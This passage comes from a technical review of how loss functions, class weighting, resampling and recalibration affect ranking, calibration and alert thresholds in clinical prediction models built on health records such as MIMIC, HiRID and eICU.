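Some models predict hundreds of outcomes at once, most of them very rare. Ho, Werne and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Label Imbalance in EHRs*, trained a transformer on CPRD, a British database of general practice records, to predict which of 1,538 diagnosis codes would appear at a patient's next visit. A visit has only a handful of these codes. They report that focal and class-balanced losses often helped the model find more of the true codes but severely reduced precision, so it would produce an impractical number of alerts.

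Their own loss reweights the errors for each code, puts more emphasis on the codes the model gets most wrong, and adds a learned term for pairs of codes that tend to occur together, such as diabetes and kidney disease. They compared losses on 200,000 patients and then trained on up to 3.2 million. The new loss produced fewer false positives with competitive recall, and its AUPRC was about the same as weighted cross-entropy's.

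The unchanged AUPRC suggests that the new loss did not rank the codes much better overall. The drop in false positives could then come largely from a different balance between precision and recall, and moving the weighted model's threshold might have the same effect. Comparing the losses at the same recall would show whether the drop comes from better ranking or from this change in balance.

In *MATA-Former & SIICU*, Zheng, Nie and colleagues (2026) predict 360 risks, such as cardiogenic shock, in an intensive care unit in eastern China. The dataset has 506,119 events but only 507 patients. A language model proposed the labels, and senior doctors then checked all the positive ones and a sample of the negative ones. The training labels are graded, as in temporal label smoothing. A label is 1 while a risk is present and decreases with distance in time before and after it. For the six-hour horizon,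 the label is 0.61 both six hours before the risk begins and six hours after it ends.

Nearly all of these labels are close to zero, but Zheng and colleagues used unweighted squared error, arguing that weights would amplify the noise in graded labels. Their reasoning is consistent with the results on HiRID. With this loss, the model's output estimates the average label rather than forecasting risk, because the label stays high after the risk has passed.

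They also report the Brier score, which few of these studies do. Among their baselines, Doctor AI, an early recurrent network, had an AUROC of 0.960 and a Brier score of 0.064. A plain transformer had a lower AUROC (0.929) but a better Brier score (0.006). AUROC alone would favor Doctor AI, even though its squared error was about ten times as large.

### Weighting and the option not to predict

In selective prediction, a model can decline to predict when its prediction is uncertain and refer the patient to a doctor. Lechuga López and colleagues tested whether giving positive cases more weight in the training loss improves selective prediction for 25 conditions in MIMIC-IV. They used three networks that combine health records with chest x-rays, and scored each network on the remaining patients as it declined more of the uncertain cases.

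Weighting barely changed how well MedFuse, the main network, ranked patients. AUROC went from 0.739 to 0.742 and AUPRC from 0.449 to 0.447. Weighting lowered the calibration error among positives in all three networks, but higher predicted risks alone would do this. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the effect on selective prediction as small, dependent on the condition and rarely significant. MedFuse's averages among the remaining patients rose more than that description suggests, from 0.705 to 0.764 for AUROC and from 0.396 to 0.532 for AUPRC, but with spreads of about 0.1.

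Such a gain can occur without a better model. The study measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. If a condition affects 7% of patients and the predicted risks are correct, hardly anyone is above 50%, so the most "uncertain" patients are those with the highest risk. Declining to predict for them removes the positives that the model identifies best. Giving positive cases a weight of 13 in the loss raises a predicted risk of 7% to about 50%, so the model declines average patients instead, and the scores rise because the high-risk patients remain. Defining uncertainty as closeness to the event rate, or to the alert threshold, would have the same effect without a new loss.

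### Where the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is over focal loss. It raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.16 for COVID-19 patients and did nothing but harm in HiRID and MIMIC-III. Several differences in design could be responsible:

- **Number of positives.** The COVID-19 training sets had 31 to 920 patients who died. HiRID has thousands of patients with circulatory failure, so cross-entropy had much less to gain from any help.
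- **Length of training.** Wanyan and colleagues stopped after six epochs, whereas Yèche and colleagues continued until the validation loss had not improved for ten.
- **Labels.** With one label per patient there is no 12-hour boundary full of unpredictable examples for focal loss to dwell on.
- **Measure.** The harm in HiRID and MIMIC-III was to AUPRC, while most of the COVID-19 results are AUROCs. This cannot be the main reason, because focal loss also raised AUPRC in the COVID-19 data, from 0.801 to 0.830.

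The results for contrastive loss conflict less when compared by the number of deaths in the training data. With more than 1,000 deaths, the loss added 0.02 or less to the AUROC for death in the Mount Sinai study and 0.006 or less in MIMIC-III. The large gains for death came with a few hundred deaths or fewer. A loss that makes better use of each positive case would produce this pattern, but so would a cross-entropy baseline that was not fully trained. The baselines do vary between studies, even in what seems to be the same cohort. For death at 24 hours, the cross-entropy LSTM in the first study had an AUROC of 0.91, and the recurrent network in the second had 0.873. This gap of nearly 0.04 is close to some of the gains attributed to the losses.

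An experiment using Zang and Wang's design, which removes positives only from the training data, could distinguish between the two explanations. It would take little work because MIMIC-III and their code are public. Cross-entropy would need its own learning rate, an output bias that starts at the log-odds of the event rate, and training until the validation loss stops improving. Repeating the random removal perhaps 20 times, leaving 100 positives each time, would show how much the results depend on which patients remain. Correcting every model's predicted risks on the same separate data would let researchers compare calibration as well as ranking.

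## Rebalancing the data or weighting the rare class

Many researchers keep cross-entropy but either change the training data so that positives are no longer rare or give positives more weight in the loss. Yang (2022) found that researchers increasingly used these methods in prediction models for health records between 2009 and 2019, but that there was no consensus on whether they help. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (2025) is the protocol for a review that will compare studies from 2009 to 2024.

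### Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE

Random undersampling drops negatives until the two classes are the same size. Our hospital's training set of 70 positives and 6,930 negatives would shrink to 140 patients. Random oversampling draws repeatedly from the positives until there are 6,930, so each appears about 99 times.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial positives that are meant to give the model more variety than exact copies would. For each real positive, it finds the most similar other positives, usually five, and places artificial patients at random points on the lines connecting the real positive to them. If the real positive has a lactate of 2 and a similar one has a lactate of 6, an artificial patient a quarter of the way along the line has a lactate of 3.

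SMOTE suits continuous variables in a table better than a sequence. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, a patient's first 48 hours are 3,648 numbers, and with only 70 positives it is hard to find a similar patient across so many dimensions. Some of those numbers also mark whether a value was measured. If one patient had a potassium test at a given hour and another didn't, an artificial patient halfway between them gets a marker of 0.5, which has no clinical meaning.

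*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found SMOTE to be the most popular of the three in clinical prediction. *Osteoporotic hip fracture prediction from risk factors available in administrative claims data* (2020) says undersampling is popular because it is simple and fast. It adds that most algorithms minimize the overall error rate, so they could do well by predicting no fractures at all. (Cross-entropy does not reward this, as the earlier section on training showed.) About 3% of the people in that study had a hip fracture. Balancing the classes fully would have meant discarding too many of the people without one, so the study kept seven negatives for every three positives, which left 20,456 people for training.

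### Tests on simulated patients

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods on logistic regression, the simplest model trained with cross-entropy, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They simulated training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, with 3 to 24 predictors and event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. For each of the 24 combinations, they drew 2,000 training sets, fitted ordinary and ridge logistic regressions, and tested them on 100,000 further patients.

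Correcting for class imbalance never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially at low event rates, in small training sets and with many predictors. This is unsurprising because undersampling reduces 2,500 patients at a 1% event rate to about 50, far too few for an ordinary regression with 24 predictors.

All three methods made the predicted risks far too high. As derived earlier, balancing the classes should raise every logit by the log of the number of negatives per positive. The calibration intercept should therefore be −4.60 at a 1% event rate, −2.20 at 10% and −0.85 at 30%. The median intercepts at these event rates were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the risks too extreme.

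The same study also used real data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumor, which was malignant in 20% of them. All the models had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. At a cutoff of 50%, the uncorrected regression had a recall of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Either balancing the data or lowering the cutoff to 19% gave a recall of 69% to 75% and a specificity of 74% to 78%. But balancing, unlike lowering the cutoff, changed the predicted risks. If doctors had used the balanced models to refer women with a predicted risk above 30%, the net benefit would have been negative, which is worse than referring nobody.

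Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to other learning methods. They varied the event rate (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the sample size (half, equal to or double the recommended minimum). They generated 2,000 datasets for each of the 18 combinations. The table gives the median AUROC, followed by the median calibration slope, for training sets of 1,797 patients at a 2% event rate (about 36 positives).

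| Method | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| XGBoost | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.82, 1.18 | 0.81, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.84, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.16 |

Balancing clearly improved how well the support vector machine and the random forest ranked patients. Neither model minimizes cross-entropy. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, whose best output is the same for every risk below 50%. At a 2% event rate hardly anyone is above 50%, so distinguishing between the other patients does little to reduce the loss. In balanced data the 50% boundary corresponds to a true risk of 2%, which lies among the risks that need to be distinguished. Logistic regression and XGBoost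 do minimize cross-entropy, as most sequential networks do, and balancing did not improve their rankings. Logistic regression without balancing ranked patients as well as the best balanced model.

The simulations included two methods that undersample internally, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, and these overestimated the risks too. (The results table prints every calibration intercept as "<0.01", which is also true of −1.3, the value the text gives for EasyEnsemble at a 20% event rate.)

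Carriero and colleagues then trained the same models on 976 patients from MIMIC-III, 166 of whom died within 90 days, and tested them on 33,122 others. Every correction produced predicted risks that were too high. Balancing slightly improved the support vector machine's ranking of patients by risk and worsened that of the other methods. The uncorrected random forest ranked patients best.

### Tests on ten clinical datasets

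*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison on real data. It covers eight types of model and ten datasets, with 605,842 patients in all and event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. The team invited developers of published models to retrain their models, changing only the balance of the training data. Each model was trained on the original data and then separately on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, each of which gave equal numbers of positives and negatives.

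The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score typically rose by 0.03 to 0.08, a large increase when the best models for rare outcomes scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

The results also allow a test of the predicted shift. At an event rate of 4.0%, the logits should rise by ln(96/4), or 3.18, so the calibration intercept should be −3.18.

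| Outcome and model | Event rate | Predicted intercept | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE | AUROC, original and undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 | 0.83, 0.82 |
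| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 | 0.89, 0.88 |
| Low blood glucose in eICU, random forest | 1.85% | −3.97 | −3.66 | −2.68 | −2.72 | 0.88, 0.91 |

(AutoGluon is software that combines several models automatically.)

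The prediction is close for undersampling in every row. It has the right sign even for sepsis, where the positive class is patients who survived and balancing makes survival look too unlikely. SMOTE follows no exact formula, so its intercepts vary.

Oversampling shifts the logits by the expected amount in some models but not in others, probably because a flexible model can isolate each positive together with its copies. Further copies then have little effect on the predicted risks of other patients, just as class weights can lose their effect on a network that has memorized its positives. Subtracting the full 3.03 from the logits of the oversampled mortality model would therefore make its predicted risks much too low.

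The random forest for low blood glucose in eICU is the only model whose AUROC clearly improved, from 0.88 to 0.91 with undersampling. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with 3.7 million measurements, undersampling stopped the majority class from dominating how the trees split the data. A simpler explanation may be ties in the predicted risks. When positives are very rare, a forest can give a large group of low-risk patients a risk of exactly zero, so it cannot rank them. Undersampling raises those risks and separates the patients. This would improve the ranking of low-risk patients but not of high-risk ones, which is consistent with the fall in AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19. Neural networks rarely produce such ties.

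The dataset most like our hospital's covers cardiovascular death in 5,636 patients with prediabetes, roughly 150 to 180 of whom died. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original data, 0.65 after undersampling and 0.62 after SMOTE.

That dataset also has one of several entries that look wrong:

- The "original" regression for cardiovascular death has an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas predicting the event rate for everyone would score 0.026. It looks as if someone had already balanced or weighted the data. The event rate is 3.2% in the text and 2.7% in the table.
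- For weekly low blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, the event rate is given as 9.6%, but the intercept after undersampling is about −1.0 instead of −2.2. An event rate near 27% would explain this, and also the original model's Brier score of 0.138, which is too high for a good model at 9.6%.
- One intercept after undersampling is +0.62 where theory predicts −0.62, so a minus sign is probably missing. A Brier score of 0.35 for death within 48 hours is probably 0.035.
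- The text reports a median change in AUPRC of −0.1 for both undersampling and oversampling. No model in the table lost more than 0.07 with either, so the figure is probably −0.01.

None of these affects the conclusion about ranking. If the first "original" model was already balanced, the study understates the harm to calibration.

### Crediting weighting with higher recall

Despite these results, many studies report that balancing or weighting helps, usually because they compare models at a cutoff of 50%. Ruan, Lan and colleagues (*Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, 2025) trained a transformer on 38,468 patients from MIMIC-III, 11.8% of whom died. They weighted deaths 7.5 to 1 and found that the weighted model missed fewer deaths at a cutoff of 50%. But for an ideal model, a 50% cutoff with this weighting is the same as a cutoff of 1/8.5, or 11.8%, without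 it. Lowering the unweighted model's cutoff would also have found more deaths, with the same increase in false alerts.

Ruan and colleagues add that the weighted models generally had higher recall at other cutoffs. A constant shift would produce this result. For example, at a cutoff of 30%, the weighted model flags everyone with an unweighted risk above 5.4%. Comparing recall at the same specificity would show whether weighting improved the ranking.

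This habit can lead researchers to discard good models. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* (2024) used a diabetes registry to predict which patients would need a lot of care the following year. Models trained with and without random oversampling had similar AUROCs, and those trained with SMOTE had lower ones. The models trained without oversampling classified almost everyone as negative, so the researchers called them "not useful" and dropped them. But these models ranked patients about as well as the randomly oversampled ones, and a lower cutoff would have raised their recall.

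### Rejecting resampling but weighting by 22

Another mistake is to assume that weighting, unlike resampling, doesn't harm calibration. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a bedside system that predicts every five minutes whether a cardiac patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. The system combines XGBoost, an LSTM and a transformer, all trained on MIMIC-IV, where 4.4% of the five-minute windows are positive. Boulanger rejects oversampling because it would distort the event rate and make the predicted risks too high, but gives positives a weight of about 22 in all three models. That weight has the same effect as including every positive 22 times, and raises the ideal logit by ln 22, or about 3.1.

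On 435,307 windows from 5,049 new patients, the LSTM had an AUROC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.334, and the transformer had an AUROC of 0.810 and an ECE of 0.372. These calibration errors are about the size the weight should cause. If a model has an AUROC of 0.805, normally distributed scores and correct risks before weighting, a weight of 22 raises its average predicted risk from 4.4% to about 37%, which gives an ECE of 0.33.

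Boulanger recognizes that the weight caused the error. The system used temperature scaling to correct both networks, but this multiplies the logits and cannot remove a constant shift. The final combined risks nonetheless had an ECE of only 0.001. The models are combined by a logistic regression, whose intercept can absorb the shift. Boulanger attributes the low ECE mostly to averaging the models, but that cannot be the reason, because combining just the LSTM and the transformer gave an ECE of 0.002 even though both gave risks that were far too high.

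### When rebalancing is reasonable

Miscalibration alone does not rule out rebalancing, because a later step can remove the shift. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, refitting only the intercept brought the median intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one case where undersampling left too few patients. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always work, but they too refitted only the intercept, which does not correct a wrong slope. Recalibration, covered in the next section, takes extra work and data, so rebalancing should offer some gain to justify it.

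One possible gain is cheaper training. The eICU dataset of blood glucose measurements has about 68,000 positives among 3.7 million records, and full balance would reduce it to about 135,000 records. But full balance also throws away more information than it needs to. When we estimate how a predictor differs between $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives with similar spread, the variance is proportional to

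$$\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}$$

With our hospital's 70 positives, reducing the negatives from 6,930 to 70 nearly doubles this variance. Keeping 700 negatives raises it by only 9% and still cuts the training set to about a ninth of its original size. The three studies all balanced the classes completely, so they do not show how well milder ratios work. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a ratio of 1 to 4 might distort the risks less, but the distortion would still be large. At a 1% event rate, even keeping ten negatives per positive makes every patient's predicted odds about ten times too high.

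Rebalancing can also put positives in every batch, whereas about half of our hospital's ordinary batches have none. The hospital could fill each batch of 64 with four positives and 60 negatives, which makes the gradient steadier and gives a contrastive loss positives to compare. The higher share of positives raises the ideal logit by 1.9, but multiplying the loss on each positive by 1/6.6 cancels this shift, so the network still estimates the true risk. Each positive appears 6.6 times per epoch, compared with 99 times in fully balanced batches. The lower weight offsets the repetition in the loss, but the network can still easily memorize 70 patients.

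*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* (2023) found that resampling increased recall but made models overestimate risk. It argues that these models can still be useful if doctors only need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients. Doctors can also do this with an uncorrected model and a suitable cutoff, so rebalancing is worthwhile only if it improves how the model ranks patients by risk or makes training practical.

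### How far this applies to sequential models

Nearly all the models in the three studies took one row of predictors per patient, and many had fewer than 20 predictors. The shift in predicted risks should also occur in sequential models, because it follows from the loss and the event rate rather than the architecture. The results for Boulanger's LSTM and transformer support this, though the shift may shrink in a network that memorizes its positive training cases.

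The evidence on ranking applies less well to sequential networks. They learn their own features in small, noisy steps, so changing the batches could help them in ways that would not help a logistic regression. However, in the direct comparisons by Yèche and colleagues and by Lechuga López and colleagues, class weights worsened the ranking or barely changed it. Those datasets had many positives, and there seems to be no comparable test of weighting or resampling on a sequential network with about 100 positive patients.

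When labels are hourly, balancing the data by dropping whole stays changes the mix of patients behind the negative labels, a problem that does not arise in tables with one row per patient. In the earlier example, 100 patients each stay five days and 13 die. The patients who die contribute 1,196 negative hours before their last day, and the survivors contribute 10,092. If a hospital drops whole stays until only 13 survivors are left, the survivors' negative hours fall to 1,508, and the share of negative hours from patients who later die rises from 11% to 44%. Because the negatives now come from a sicker mix of patients, the risks no longer shift by the same amount for everyone, and no constant can correct them. The hospital should instead drop negative hours at random across all stays. It should remove only their labels from the loss and keep the measurements in the sequence, because the network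 needs them to predict the hours that follow.

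## Recalibrating the risks and setting an alert threshold

If a hospital knows the class weight, sampling rate or focusing parameter used in training, it can recover the true risks with an exact formula, provided the network behaves like the ideal one. Often it doesn't, so the hospital has to fit a correction on patients the network did not train on. The hospital should make this correction before setting the alert threshold, because otherwise a threshold of 10% might flag patients whose true risk is 3%.

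### Four fitted corrections

All four methods start from the network's output for each patient. The first three work on the logit $z$, and $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function.

| Method | Corrected risk | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | $\sigma(z+b)$ | Risks that are too high or too low overall |
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$ | Risks that are too extreme or too moderate around 50% |
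| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | Both a wrong level and a wrong spread |
| Isotonic regression | $g(z)$, any curve that never falls | Any distortion that keeps patients in order |

Fitting the intercept means choosing the $b$ that makes the corrected risks add up to the number of events. This correction suits models trained with class weights or on balanced data, where the main error is a constant shift. Fitting temperature or Platt scaling means choosing the parameter values that minimize cross-entropy on the separate data.

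Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks but badly suited to rare outcomes. A logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever $T$ is, so every patient with a predicted risk above 50% stays above 50%. Platt scaling also fits an intercept, which can shift these predictions below 50%. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one highly overconfident model from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling also failed on class-weighted tree models of customer behavior. The paper attributes this to the two-peaked distribution of the models' outputs, but the missing intercept would be enough to explain it.

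Isotonic regression minimizes $\sum_i (y_i-g(z_i))^2$ over all curves $g$ that never fall. The fitted curve is a step function, and each step above zero must contain at least one positive, so 15 positives allow at most 16 different risks, including zero. Everyone who scores below the lowest-scoring positive gets a risk of exactly zero. With an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, this group includes roughly 30% of patients.

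The first three corrections are strictly increasing (as long as $a$ is positive), so they leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression gives patients on the same step the same risk, which can change the AUROC.

Isotonic regression's flexibility also makes it overfit. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), Platt scaling gave calibration slopes of 0.79 to 1.00 on the test set, compared with 0.51 to 0.83 for isotonic regression. Platt scaling worsened the balanced Brier score for every model, which is expected because that score rewards risks suited to a 50% event rate. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) also found that Platt scaling helped in cancer survival models and isotonic regression did not.

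### Platt scaling on 15 positives

Suppose our hospital trained its network with a class weight of 99. In the 1,500 validation patients, the predicted risks add up to about 360, but only 15 patients had the event. The exact correction subtracts 4.6 from every logit, which reduces the sum of the risks to about 9. Platt scaling on the same patients gives $a=0.8$ and $b=-4.0$. A network output of 90% has a logit of 2.2, so the corrected logit is 0.8 × 2.2 − 4.0 = −2.24, which is a risk of 9.6%.

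Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give formulas from which we can work out how uncertain these values are. If $p$ is a patient's true risk, $\eta$ its logit and $W=p(1-p)$, the variances of a fitted intercept (with the slope fixed at 1) and a fitted slope are

$$\frac{1}{n\,E[W]}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{E[W]}{n\left(E[W]\,E[W\eta^2]-E[W\eta]^2\right)}$$

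When the outcome is rare, $n\,E[W]$ is only slightly smaller than the number of positives. Here it is 14.5, assuming an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, and adding more negatives would hardly change it. The standard errors are then about 0.26 for $b$ and 0.18 for $a$, so $b$ could be anywhere from −4.5 to −3.5 and $a$ from 0.45 to 1.15.

| Network's output | Intercept only | Platt scaling | 95% range for Platt scaling |
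|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1–0.8% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.1–3.0% |
| 90% | 14% | 9.6% | 4–21% |
| 98% | 46% | 29% | 9–64% |

The uncertainty in the correction is tolerable for typical patients but very large for those at highest risk, the patients an alert is for. Fitting only the intercept ($b=-4.05$) is more stable, but it leaves the logits too spread out and gives the last group a risk of 46% instead of 29%.

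We can't tell from the data which is right, because 0.8 is only about one standard error from 1. Vergouwe and colleagues (2017) propose a series of statistical tests for this choice in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*. The procedure moves from the original model to a new intercept, then a new slope, then new coefficients, taking each step only if the new patients provide enough evidence. For a prostate cancer model, it selected a new intercept, while re-estimating all the coefficients led to overfitting, with a slope of 0.86. It would most likely select a new intercept for our hospital too, which is a sensible default with 15 positives.

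A better option is to use more positives. If the hospital fits the correction on cross-validated predictions for all 85 positives outside the test set, the range for an output of 98% narrows to 18–43%.

Checking the recalibrated risks is just as hard, because the calibration slope measured on the 15 test positives has a 95% interval about 0.9 wide. By the same formulas, narrowing it to 0.3 would take around 130 positives. For a COVID-19 model with a 43% event rate, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a requirement of 408 positives. Riley and colleagues quote rules of thumb of at least 100 events for a slope and 200 for a calibration curve, but prefer calculations tailored to the model.

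### Corrections in three recent models

Platt scaling works well when there are enough positives and the patient population stays the same. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a network on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital after the first 48 hours of intensive care. About 13% of patients died, but the training batches held roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. On three test sets from the same hospital, the ECE was 0.17 to 0.19. The full shift from balancing would cause an ECE of about 0.20 in a model with this AUROC, so nearly all of the error was predictable from the balancing.

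Platt scaling, fitted on 3,037 validation patients, 399 of whom had died, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.010 and 0.015. The calibration slopes were then 0.90 to 0.98.

The same correction worked only partly on 54,696 patients from the 205 hospitals in eICU. It lowered the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.088, and the calibration intercept was close to ideal at −0.08. But the slope was 0.72, so when one patient's predicted odds were ten times another's, the actual odds were only about five times as high. A gradient boosting model trained without balancing had a good Brier score in eICU before any correction (0.086), and the correction from Boston made it slightly worse (0.088). A correction fitted at one hospital reflects that hospital's patients, and Uddin and colleagues conclude that each new site would need its own.

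In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, Sadanandan (2026) used focal loss to train an LSTM that also takes radiology reports as input. Every hour, the model predicts whether the patient will die, or start vasopressors or mechanical ventilation, within 24 hours. One of these events follows within 24 hours for about 2.8% of the hours. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.26 lowered the ECE from 0.213 to 0.024 and the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.030.

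Sadanandan fitted the temperature on the test set and acknowledges that it should come from separate data. Because this meant fitting only one number with 23,273 positive hours, it probably made calibration look only slightly better than it was. The problem would be more serious at our hospital, where the test set has only 15 positives. An intercept fitted on them would make the average predicted risk match the observed rate in the test set exactly, even if it is off by half for the next 10,000 patients.

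A bigger problem is that much of the error remained after the correction. Predicting zero for every hour would give an ECE of 0.028, hardly worse than the corrected model's 0.024. Predicting 2.8% for every hour would give a Brier score of 0.027, which is better than the corrected model's. The loss also gave positives three times the weight of negatives and smoothed the labels, and both push up low risks in a way that temperature scaling can't undo. The corrected risks were also too high for the hours that triggered alerts. Every hour above Sadanandan's alert threshold (0.47 on the original scale) has a corrected risk of at least 39%, but only 25% of those hours were positive. Platt scaling would probably have done better, since it can also lower the overall level of predicted risk.

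*Estimating Calibrated Risks Using Focal Loss and Gradient-Boosted Trees* (2025) compares the exact formula for focal loss with fitted corrections. It used XGBoost to predict a type of cancer in lung transplant patients, of whom 1.14% (about 330) developed it within a year. Before correction, the tenth of patients with the lowest predictions had an average predicted risk of 7.6% and an actual risk of 0.2%. The tenth with the highest predictions had a predicted risk of 18.5% and an actual risk of 5.2%. The exact formula lowered the average predictions for these two groups to 0.35% and 4.4%, without using any extra patients.

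The median calibration slope was 2.74 before correction, 1.14 with the exact formula, 1.07 with Platt scaling and 0.99 with isotonic regression. But isotonic regression had a worse Brier score, which the study attributes to the small number of positives. That may not be the only reason, because isotonic regression's slope was worse (0.85) for cancer within ten years, which had more positives but far fewer patients.

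Focal loss had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy at one year, 0.755 against 0.736. This difference is smaller than the standard error of each AUROC, which is nearly 0.03 because each test set had only about 100 positives. At longer horizons the two losses performed about equally.

### From costs to a threshold

Once the risks are right, the threshold follows from the harm of the two possible errors. Let $M$ be the harm of not alerting for a patient who will have the event, and $F$ the harm of a false alert. For a patient with risk $p$, staying silent costs $pM$ on average and alerting costs $(1-p)F$. Alerting is better when

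$$p>t=\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 10%. The harm of a missed event, $M$, should include only the harm an alert could prevent. If prompt treatment prevents one death in five, $M$ is a fifth of the harm of a death. Riley and colleagues advise choosing such thresholds with clinicians and patient groups.

The net benefit formula used earlier to compare models can be derived from the same two harms. The alerts prevent harm of $TP\times M$ and cause harm of $FP\times F$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $nM$ gives the formula, because $F/M$ equals $t/(1-t)$.

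The table applies this to our hospital's 10,000 admissions, of which 100 are positive, assuming a model with an AUROC of 0.80, normally distributed scores and calibrated risks.

| Threshold | Harm of a miss, in false alerts | Alerts | Events flagged | Alerts per true event | Net benefit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2,805 | 72 | 39 | 45 |
| 2% | 49 | 1,216 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 5% | 19 | 256 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
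| 10% | 9 | 53 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

At a threshold of 10%, there are about six false alerts for each true one. This is fewer than nine because the nine-to-one ratio of harms applies to a patient whose risk is exactly 10%, and most flagged patients have a higher risk.

A wrong correction can make alerts worse than having none. If every patient's predicted odds are twice the true odds, a threshold of 10% flags everyone with a true risk above 5.3%. The hospital gets 231 alerts instead of 53, and the net benefit falls from 3 to −3. The Platt correction fitted on 15 positives could easily be this far off for a patient with a 10% risk.

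Some hospitals instead start from the number of alerts their staff can handle. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) points out that the alert rate on new patients need not match the rate planned on validation data. If our hospital sets the threshold to flag 15 of its 1,500 validation patients (1%), the rate among later patients could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%. A threshold based on capacity also implies a ratio of harms, which is worth calculating to check whether it is defensible.

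### Alerts per hour and alerts per event

A model that predicts every hour has many more chances to be wrong. If our hospital's patients stay five days on average, the model makes 1.2 million predictions. Even with a specificity of 99%, about 12,000 of these are false alerts. If the model detects 80 events, that is 150 false alerts per detected event.

An alert system's measured performance depends on how alerts are counted as well as on the model. If a model alerts in each of the 12 hours before a patient's circulatory failure, that is 12 correct alerts when counted per time point but one detection when counted per event. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* counts recall per event and precision per alert, and silences the system for 30 minutes after each alert. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) allows only one alert to match each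 episode of deterioration, so 11 of the 12 would count as false. It also reports the raw number of alerts per detected event, probably the figure that matters most to a nurse.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system, in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The first evaluation used the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. The second evaluation used hourly predictions of sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital could not select scores as the first evaluation did, because it doesn't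 know in advance when sepsis will begin.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 227,091 stays in four American health systems. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. There were 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, 21 to 35 when it had to occur within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 when it had to occur within four hours. Alert burdens should therefore be compared between studies only when they count sepsis over the same period after an alert.

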